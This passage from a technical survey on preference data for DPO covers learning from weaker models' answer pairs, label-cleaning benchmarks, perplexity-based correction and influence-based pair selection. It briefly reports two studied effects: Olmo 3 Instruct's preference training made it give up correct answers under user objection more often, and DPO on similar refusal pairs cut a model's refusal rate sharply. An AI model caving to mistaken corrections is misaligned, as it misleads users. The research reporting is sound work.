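| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o's labels | – | – | 63.0 |

Two of the three pairs show a model learning from weaker ones. In one, Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 11.4 points below Tülu, yet training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5B model raised Tülu's score by 2.1 points. The best pair doesn't quite show this, since Qwen 2.5 3B scored slightly higher than Tülu did before training.

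Supervised fine-tuning on weak answers makes a model worse because it trains the model to imitate them. In a pilot experiment, Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the chosen answers in the remaining pairs lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

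The contrast was larger in a test with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using three headings in both answers left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

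### Why the difference can be enough

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is $\log\big(p_C(y\mid x)/p_R(y\mid x)\big)$, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Here $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer. Putting this reward into the formula for DPO's ideal policy gives

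$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Only the ratio between the probabilities the two models give an answer matters. Suppose the chosen model gives the correct freezer temperature in 40% of its answers, the rejected model in 20%, and the model under training in 80%. If answers differ only in being right or wrong, the ratio is 2 for right answers and 0.75 for wrong ones. At $\beta=1$, the ideal policy is right 91% of the time, and a smaller $\beta$ raises that percentage. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers would lower the model's accuracy from 80% towards 40%.

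Geng and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that amounts to a direction in a space with many dimensions. The closer a classifier's direction is to the true one, the more accurate it is. Training a student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it, on average, along

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

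where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the directions of the stronger and weaker teachers. The stronger teacher lies closer to the truth, so this difference points partly towards the truth even if both teachers are poor. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, which in a space with many dimensions rarely line up with the student's own errors. If training goes on too long, though, the student learns those errors too.

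For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the proof requires about 2,000 dimensions to guarantee that at least 90% of such teacher pairs help. Two typical teachers with these accuracies disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the weaker one is right on about 39% of those. The student can therefore improve even though many of the informative preference pairs rank the wrong answer higher.

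The proof relies on the teachers' errors being unrelated to the student's. The formula for the ideal policy also amplifies every trait that the chosen model shows more often than the rejected one, including unwanted traits.

### How often the size rule is wrong

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. The size rule isn't necessarily wrong on the other 19.5%, since GPT-4o also makes mistakes. When Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers, the average score was 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the size rule. Changing about a fifth of the labels to match a much stronger judge therefore didn't raise the average score. This is consistent with the flipping experiments, in which flipping the first 20% of labels did relatively little damage.

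*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the rule against known correct answers, using seven pairs of models. The rule ordered 84.5–89.1% of answer pairs correctly on search tasks, but only 66.3–66.8% on reasoning tasks. These figures cover only the 17.6–23.6% of pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong, so they couldn't be ranked this way.

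Correctness may also be the wrong test of whether answers are ranked in the right order. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Nemotron-4B answer 3,500 mathematics problems and used the answers to train Nemotron-8B, which started at about 71.1%. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%, but the reverse preference also improved the model. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. Because opposite orders both helped, some of the gain may also have nothing to do with the labels.

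The order of the answers mattered in a control experiment by Geng and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model from the same family, which raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with every label reversed lowered the score to 63.2.

### Olmo 3 and its side effects

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used the size rule for its open reasoning models. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers to 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected ones. The developers usually had a judge rank answers from many models, but too few open reasoning models were available for that to work well. They removed unsuitable chosen answers but left the rejected ones unfiltered, reasoning that a bad rejected answer can provide a useful contrast.

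Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, although the score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 79.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO, reaching 74.1 compared with 71.9 without it, in single runs.

These answers weren't weak by Geng and colleagues' standard, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The result shows that a pair can be useful even when its chosen answer is no longer worth imitating. Lee and colleagues replicated this more cleanly with weak answers. They paired answers from a 7B and a 3B reasoning model without checking correctness, and the pairs improved Nemotron-8B about as much as verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning Nemotron-8B on the 7B model's answers made it worse.

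For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version without long reasoning, the developers combined 125,000 size-rule pairs with 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 longer conversations. Blank and colleagues found that this stage made the model more likely to abandon correct answers when users objected. They asked the 7B model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then had the user object. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on the size-rule pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%.

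The training text contained no clear example of a model giving in to a user's mistaken correction, and only 11 conversations included a factual correction at all. But Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 further pairs of models, the log of the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the trained model gave in. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples barely reduced the habit, so it seems to come from small differences spread throughout the data.

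Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that such differences can also crowd out the intended signal. If the chosen model has a stylistic habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, a guess based only on that habit identifies the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses headings in 90% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing from headings alone which model wrote an answer is right 80% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't lower that accuracy. On mathematics prompts, a simple classifier that used only formatting, not length, to separate chosen from rejected answers scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

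Curci and colleagues' benchmark results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues. Judged answers from many models raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average. Yet the policies ranked single-pair training data much more accurately, which suggests they were learning the style. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested, but the gains remained well below those from judged data, so a lack of variety explains only part of the gap.

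The two teams used different model families to write the answers, and Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models. These differences may explain the disagreement, since Geng and colleagues' pairs also matched judged data when they trained OLMo-2-7B. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* reports another failure that supports the more cautious view. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7B search model's answers to those of the 3B version lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

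### When the two answers are too similar

As in the overoptimization experiments, DPO can make both answers in a pair less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. The fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, as often seems to happen in general training. But they found that the lost probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

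In their simplest test, they trained OLMo-1B on one prompt to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each word is represented by one number, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and the more emphatic "Never" at −1.5. DPO pushes the network's internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected words, which is $-1-(-1.5)=0.5$. Each word's score changes by its own number times 0.5, so "Never" loses 0.75, "No" loses 0.5 and "Yes" gains 0.5. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. Real word vectors have many dimensions, but the same thing happens when subtraction cancels most of what the two words share.

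For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S^+,S^-\rangle-\lVert S^+\rVert^2.$$

$S^+$ and $S^-$ are the sums of the network's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen and rejected answers. A high score means that the model's representation of the rejected answer overlaps strongly with that of the chosen one. Computing the score takes one pass through the data and no training.

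To test CHES, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by their scores and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this loss. CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so they corrected the score for length before using it as a filter.

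They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Choosing the winner at random gave similar results, so the order of the two refusals wasn't the problem. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest corrected scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate more than adding a likelihood term to the loss did. Refusals fell again when more than about 15% of the pairs were kept.

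Geng and colleagues later saw likelihood displacement in a more ordinary setting. Training Tülu to prefer Qwen 2.5 72B's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model lowered Tülu's benchmark average, and both the preferred and rejected answers became less probable. They suspect this is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because DPO then suppresses good behaviour.

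### Answer quality, order and difference

The quality of the answers in a preference dataset, whether the answers are ranked correctly, and how much they differ are separate properties. The two 72B datasets had excellent chosen answers but made the model worse, while the 3B answers in the best small-model dataset were no better than what the model could already write.

Geng and colleagues more systematically compared the effects of the chosen answers' quality and their difference from the rejected ones, building datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. GPT-4o rated each model's answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark performance rose with the average gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same curve. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they roughly matched the trained model's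 own level, but further improvement added little.

On this evidence, the quality gap between the two answers matters most for offline training, as long as their order is right more often than not. A larger gap can also make up for having fewer pairs. Lee and colleagues found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps could match or beat training on their full set of 16,500. The results were most consistent when they measured the gap by how well each reasoning step followed from the last. Overall scores are less reliable for choosing pairs, because a judge may raise an answer's score as much for extra headings as for better reasoning.

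## Thirteen ways of cleaning preference data compared

Developers can search a preference dataset for bad pairs automatically, then delete them or reverse their labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared thirteen ways of doing this in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The best one deletes a pair if most of six reward models score its rejected answer higher than its chosen one. It raised the average reward of the trained model's answers from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic's dialogues, but only from 4.11 to 4.25 on UltraFeedback. Most of the other methods produced a worse model than no cleaning did on at least one dataset.

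### How the detectors work

The first family of methods uses a language model as a judge. GPT-4o reads a prompt with both answers in random order and scores each from 1 to 10. The method treats the label as wrong if the rejected answer scores higher.

The second family uses reward models, either to measure a reward gap or to vote. To measure the gap, Yeh and Li trained eight models on the dataset itself, averaged the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's across the models, and flagged a fixed share of pairs with the lowest averages. Their notes on compute describe these as DPO models, so the scores are presumably implicit rewards, which tend to rank answers less accurately than separate reward models do. For voting, they used six public reward models that score well on RewardBench, a test of how well such models rank answers. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected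 answer higher. One version flags a pair only if all six models vote against its label, and the other if at least four do.

The third family consists of heuristics that don't check the label. Two of them use a model that attaches descriptive tags to each prompt. One keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, as a sign of complexity, and the other keeps 6,000 prompts with varied tags. The remaining heuristics use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $t$ tokens of a text an average log-probability of $\bar\ell$, the perplexity is $e^{-\bar\ell}$. The instruction-following difficulty of an answer is

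$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{\mathrm{ppl}(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{ppl}(y)}.$$

An IFD above 1 means that the prompt makes the answer harder to predict, which suggests that the prompt and answer don't belong together. A very low IFD suggests that the model has little left to learn from that answer. One method removes preference pairs whose chosen answer has an IFD in either range. Another subtracts the rejected answer's IFD from the chosen answer's and acts on the pairs with the lowest results.

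The judge, the reward gap, the two votes and the IFD comparison each have two versions, one that removes the flagged pairs and one that flips their labels. The two tag methods and the plain IFD filter bring the total to thirteen.

### Results on four datasets

Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen answers of each cleaned dataset, then trained it with DPO for one pass at $\beta=0.1$. They used four datasets: Anthropic's dialogues (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), which covers harmful requests, and HelpSteer2 (8,677), whose preferences come from crowdworkers. URM, a reward model outside the committee of six, scored the trained models' answers to test prompts. Its average scores can be compared only within a column, because each dataset has its own prompts.

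| Detector | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
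| Unanimous vote | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Most complex prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Most varied prompts | Keep 6,000 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| IFD | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| IFD comparison | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| IFD comparison | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

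Removal by majority vote scored highest on every dataset. Removal by GPT-4o alone raised the score slightly on three, but lowered it on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66.

The advantage of majority removal carried over to most other losses. Yeh and Li repeated the test with seven of them, including IPO, SLiC and rDPO, and the reward rose in 26 of 28 comparisons. In one of the two exceptions, the score with CPO (contrastive preference optimization) on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31. The rDPO loss is meant to correct for random flips, but even on data cleaned by majority vote, it scored lower on all four datasets than ordinary DPO did on the original data.

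Whether majority removal helped depended more on the dataset than on the base model. It raised the reward of all four other base models, which ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters, on both Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight comparisons, and one of those gains was 0.004.

### Removing pairs or flipping labels

With the same detector, removing flagged pairs gave a higher reward than flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. One reason is that flipping makes a correct label wrong when the detector flags it by mistake. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 15% of the correct ones. Flipping every flagged label would correct 1,400 labels but make 1,200 others wrong.

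Removing the flagged pairs leaves 600 wrong labels among 7,400. Flipping their labels instead corrects 1,400 but makes 1,200 correct ones wrong, and the 600 wrong labels that the detector missed remain. The last column gives the number of error-free labels that would be about as informative, using the factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ from the counting argument for random flips.

| Treatment | Pairs left | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Worth in error-free labels |
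|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| Remove | 7,400 | 600 | 8.1% | 5,200 |
| Flip | 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% | 4,100 |

Flipping reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, and here 54% are. Removal lowers the share of errors whenever the detector flags wrong labels at a higher rate than correct ones, so even a fairly poor detector can be useful. With $\varepsilon$ for the share of wrong labels, $t$ for the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ for the share of correct labels that it flags, the error rates afterwards are

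$$\text{remove: }\frac{\varepsilon(1-t)}{\varepsilon(1-t)+(1-\varepsilon)(1-f)},\qquad \text{flip: }\varepsilon(1-t)+(1-\varepsilon)f.$$

Flipping becomes the better choice when the detector is accurate. If the detector catches 95% of the errors and flags only 1% of the correct labels, removal leaves 1.2% of the labels wrong and flipping leaves 1.8%. But flipping keeps all 10,000 pairs, which are then worth about 9,300 error-free labels, compared with 7,600 after removal. The benchmark results give weak evidence for this. The unanimous vote is the strictest of the voting rules, so its flags should be the most reliable, and it is the only detector with which flipping did better than removal on two datasets.

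The calculation also assumes that every bad pair contains a good answer mislabeled as rejected. Many don't, since reversed labels are only one of the problems Yeh and colleagues found in Anthropic's data. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or made up, and swapping the label doesn't improve either answer. In this benchmark, a wrong flip also harms the initial fine-tuning as well as the preference learning, because the fine-tuning imitates whichever answer is labeled as chosen.

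### Why a vote can help

Yeh and Li attribute the success of the majority vote to the variety of its judges. If the judges are six reward models that each rank 75% of pairs correctly and make independent errors, at least four will vote against a wrong label 83% of the time and against a correct one 4% of the time. A single model of the same accuracy would catch 75% of the wrong labels and flag 25% of the correct ones. Requiring all six votes would flag almost no correct labels but catch only 18% of the wrong ones.

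The six models in the committee aren't independent, however, and the more their mistakes coincide, the closer their vote comes to a single model's judgment. One of them, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, uses another member, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, as its backbone, according to Dorka's model card. Dorka, who wrote *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, also trained part of QRM on the Skywork preference data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the 80,000 pairs they selected from open datasets to develop the Skywork models.

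Yeh and Li offer a more specific explanation for why GPT-4o did worse than the committee. They read 100 of Anthropic's pairs on which the two disagreed and found that the answers were usually of similar quality. When both answers were harmful, GPT-4o picked the recorded winner about half the time, which kept the pair. Yeh and Li say the committee's mixed votes made removal more likely, but that doesn't follow from the voting rule, which keeps a pair when the vote splits three–three. If six models voted by independent coin toss, at least four would oppose the label only 34% of the time, compared with 50% for a single model. The committee's advantage more probably comes from making fewer mistakes on pairs where one answer really is better.

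### How far to trust the benchmark

Nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong, so PrefCleanBench can't measure how many errors a detector catches or how many correct labels it flags. Researchers also disagree about whether the datasets need cleaning. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF as nearly free of noise and uses their labels as ground truth in its label-flipping experiments.

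Using reward models both to clean the data and to grade the result can also inflate scores. If the committee and the grader both overrate long answers, the committee will remove pairs in which a short answer won, the policy will learn to write longer answers, and its score will rise whether or not its answers improve. URM learned how to weight its quality criteria from an earlier version of the Skywork collection, so it probably has some of the same biases as the committee.

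Results from two alternative graders partly address this objection. With both graders, majority removal improved the model on Anthropic's data, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Their results differed on UltraFeedback, where one of them, a smaller QRM model, gave every cleaning method a lower score than no cleaning. The small gain on UltraFeedback may therefore depend on the choice of grader.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the answers of models trained on cleaned and original data. They report a win-tie rate, which counts a tie as a success, and it was above one half in 45 of 52 cases. The average reward rose in only 22 of them. If two equally good models tie on a share $u$ of prompts and split the rest evenly, the win-tie rate is

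$$u+\tfrac12(1-u)=\tfrac12+\tfrac{u}{2},$$

so with 30% ties it would be 65% without any improvement. With 200 prompts per comparison, chance alone can also move it by about 7 points in either direction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by unanimous vote had a win-tie rate of 52.5% even though the average reward fell from 6.32 to 3.27.

That fall is also puzzling because the majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others, yet unanimous removal halved the reward and majority removal raised it to 8.48. The other two graders also scored the unanimous version far below no cleaning, so the cause isn't a quirk of URM. Yeh and Li don't explain the fall. They did only one training run per setting, so it may come from a failed run.

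The best share of pairs to remove is also uncertain. Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% with the reward gap and the IFD comparison, and concluded that the best share was between 20% and 30%. But by average reward, 10% was best in four of the eight combinations of method and dataset. For the reward gap on Anthropic's data, the four scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06. There is no obvious reason for 20% to do worse than both 10% and 30%, so differences of a few tenths are probably noise. The main results use the best of the four shares for these methods, which somewhat inflates their scores.

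The tag methods ignore the labels and keep only about 4% of Anthropic's pairs, yet they raised the reward from 6.00 to about 6.7. Some of this gain could come from shorter training. At the stated batch size of 64, the model receives roughly 94 DPO updates instead of 2,500, and in the overoptimization experiments, policies often got worse before the end of the first pass through the data. Training on a random 6,000 pairs would test this explanation, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

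### Correcting labels by perplexity

Flipping works much better when the errors really are flips. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, created such errors and developed a method, PerpCorrect, to find and reverse them. It needs a small set of pairs with trustworthy labels. A copy of the model trains on these with DPO, after which it should find good answers less surprising than bad ones. For every other pair, the method computes

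$$D=\log\mathrm{ppl}(x,y_w)-\log\mathrm{ppl}(x,y_l).$$

If someone has marked the zero-degree freezer answer as chosen, a well-trained copy gives that answer a lower probability than the minus-18 answer, and $D$ is positive.

PerpCorrect then fits two bell curves to the values of $D$, one for correct labels and one for flipped labels, each scaled by its estimated share of the data. Where the curves cross, a label is equally likely to be right or wrong. Flipping only the labels beyond that point follows the rule from the calculation above, provided the curves fit well. The curves overlap heavily at first, so the method trains the copy further on the pairs it can classify most confidently, reversing the labels it classifies as wrong, and repeats the process.

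Kong and colleagues tested this with Llama2-7B on Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's data in which better answers replace the original chosen ones. The table gives what they call reward accuracy, as a percentage.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO after PerpCorrect | PPO | PPO after PerpCorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| 20% | 82.6 | 96.2 | 92.7 | 94.0 |
| 30% | 68.5 | 95.5 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
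| 40% | 53.2 | 94.9 | 86.3 | 93.2 |

Without correction, DPO lost 39 points between 10% and 40% flips and PPO lost 10, but the two columns measure different things. Kong and colleagues describe the DPO figure as the policy's win rate against the test set's chosen answers, whereas the PPO figure is how often the reward model scores the chosen answer higher. The PPO figures therefore don't measure the quality of the final PPO policy's answers. The gap fits the idea that a reward model averages out random errors better than a DPO policy does, but the difference in measures could also contribute to it.

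With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO reached 95.4% accuracy using 50 trustworthy pairs, compared with 81.4% using 10 and 96.0% using 200. Fifty pairs probably suffice because Golden HH is easy. Its chosen answers come from a different and better source than its rejected ones, and the copy can learn to tell the sources apart. On OpenAssistant's conversations, a harder dataset, the smaller model phi-2 reached only 68.5% after correction at the same flip rate, although plain DPO scored 52.4%, close to chance.

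Building the trustworthy set also takes care. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes sets of 256 and 512 pairs in which the researchers flipped a label only when three different language models all judged it wrong. Flipping makes most sense with a cautious detector like this one.

More recent methods handle doubtful labels during training instead of cleaning the dataset first. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects the labels, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less reliable pairs less weight. The second paper compares both methods on UltraFeedback with Qwen2.5-1.5B, measuring win rates against DPO trained for two passes on unflipped labels. After one pass, win rates fell between no flips and the highest flip rate from 37.8% to 26.4% for plain DPO, from 48.5% to 32.6% for PLC-DPO, and from 48.8%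 to 31.6% for the weighting method. PLC-DPO and the weighting method thus did about equally well. With longer training, PLC-DPO stayed near 54% at every flip rate. The flips were again random, and the results don't apply to pairs with two bad answers.

### Selecting pairs by their influence

Another approach ignores whether a label is right and estimates whether training on the pair helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a pair's influence, which they approximate by

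$$\mathrm{IF}(d)=\big\langle\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{val}},\;\nabla_\theta\ell(d)\big\rangle.$$

Here $\ell(d)$ is the DPO loss on training pair $d$, and $L_{\mathrm{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate validation set. A small training step on $d$ changes the validation loss by about $-\eta\,\mathrm{IF}(d)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Pairs with high influence should therefore be the most useful.

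Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs by influence and continued DPO separately on the lowest, middle and highest third, using two models of about a billion parameters or less. With the lowest third, the average margin on test pairs turned negative. With the highest third, the average margin kept growing, but the test loss eventually rose because margins shrank on many pairs while growing large on a few. Only the middle third improved both measures steadily. The researchers' explanation is that the validation labels also contain errors and matters of taste, so a model trained on pairs that agree with them extremely well may fit those peculiarities.

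Computing the influence of those 5,000 pairs took ten hours on one processor for Llama-3.2-1B. A substitute that took five minutes uses each pair's margin and its loss under the current model minus its loss under a second model trained on the validation set. The method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both measures. The next table gives percentage win rates on AlpacaEval against the model before DPO.

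| Training pairs from UltraFeedback | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% selected by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% selected by the influence substitute | 87.1 | 71.5 |
| The pairs that the substitute dropped | 61.2 | 58.3 |

The random selection, a control that PrefCleanBench lacks, didn't help Llama and barely changed Qwen's result, so the gains from the other selections can't come merely from training on fewer pairs. The substitute raised Llama's average win rate over four sets of test prompts from 77.8% to 86.6%. It also beat training on all the pairs in many cases when Zhang, Wang and colleagues flipped some of the validation labels.

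Both numbers depend on the model being trained, and the selected pairs differed between models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that a pair's value depends on the model as well as the data. GPT-4's scores, which are the same for every model, helped Llama but not Qwen. But the external reward model improved both, so much of a pair's value seems to be shared between the two models.

Filtering by influence has helped reward models less. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and removed the 10% with the most harmful influence scores. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which wasn't statistically significant with 1,000 test pairs. They also ranked pairs by gradient similarity, the simplified measure that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use. Removing the most helpful 30% by this measure reduced accuracy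 to chance. So the pairs with the highest influence can be essential in a mixed dataset even if a policy overfits when it trains on them alone.

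## Checks to run before training

Before training on a preference dataset, a developer should have careful people relabel a few hundred randomly chosen pairs without seeing the original labels. The relabelled pairs give an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on a model, and the developer can use them to test any quicker check.

An invented dataset shows where this check fits among the others. It has 10,000 pairs of answers to household questions, such as how cold a freezer should be. Each pair has one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model, and 38 annotators chose between them.

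### Faults in the records

A program can find some faults without judging any answers. In the household dataset it finds these:

| Fault | Records | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra copies of a pair | 180 | Remove |
| The same two answers with opposite labels | 80 | Remove |
| Blank or identical answers | 50 | Remove |
| An answer cut off at a length limit | 110 | Remove |
| A prompt that is also in a test set | 80 | Remove |
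| A batch whose labels all favour the lower score | 300 | Reverse the labels |

This leaves 9,500 pairs, 250 from each annotator. Reversing 300 labels at once is safe because the supplier of that batch used 1 as the best score, while everyone else used 5.

Contradictory labels are easy to overlook. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes removing a record as a duplicate if its conversation, chosen answer and rejected answer all match another record's. This rule misses records with the same answers but opposite labels, so a developer should put the two answers in a fixed order before comparing records. To find overlap with test sets, the Skywork team searched for shared runs of words, then had a language model discard matches that were only common phrases. None of the newly found matches was real contamination.

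Popular datasets may have few of these faults left. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports 11 duplicates and 101 records with an empty answer among 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs, or under 0.2%. A range check would have missed the false 10s in UltraFeedback, because 10 is a permitted score. Comparing two scores for the same answer would probably have exposed them.

The whole step might take a programmer a day, and it can't detect a wrong label in a well-formed record. This is also when to separate training data from validation data. *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical textbook, recommends splitting them by prompt or conversation so that closely related pairs don't end up in both sets.

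### Relabelling a random sample

The developer draws 400 of the 9,500 pairs at random and gives each to three reviewers. The reviewers see the answers in random order and can say that neither is better or that both are bad. The majority agrees with the original label on 240 pairs, prefers the other answer on 100, and chooses neither answer on the remaining 60.

So 25% of the labels are wrong. For a share $\hat p$ found in $n$ pairs, the 95% interval is about

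$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

which is 4.2 points either way here. The 9,500 pairs therefore contain somewhere between 2,000 and 2,800 wrong labels. With 100 pairs the margin would be 8.5 points, and halving it takes four times as many pairs. The size of the dataset hardly matters, so 400 pairs would do almost as well for a million.

A loss that corrects for flipped labels needs the flip rate among only those pairs where one answer is better. The reviewers found 340 such pairs, and in 29% of them the worse answer is labelled as preferred. If the reviewers err on 5% of pairs, the earlier correction for imperfect judges lowers this rate to 27%.

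*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.67 per human preference label, so 1,200 judgements would cost about $800. Careful reviewers will probably cost more. At five minutes per judgement, the work would take 100 hours.

Automatic error detection takes less work than human review, but it can miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes an audit of scanned documents used to test image classifiers. Automatic methods estimated an error rate of 2–6%, whereas human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of pages. The automatic methods found only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels. These percentages won't carry over to preference data, but they show why a detector should be tested on human-reviewed pairs before developers rely on it. The full review took seven annotators about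 two years, so most developers will be able to review only a sample.

Blind review misses any mistake that the reviewers share with the original annotators. The 400 reviewed pairs serve as a clean test set, which leaves 9,100 for training.

### How well a shortcut predicts the label

A shortcut is a feature, such as length, that predicts the label without anyone reading the answers. Measuring one takes almost no effort. In the household dataset, the longer answer won 64% of the time, the larger model's answer 62%, and the answer shown first 56%. If a feature were unrelated to the label, its win rate over 9,500 pairs would rarely differ from 50% by more than one percentage point.

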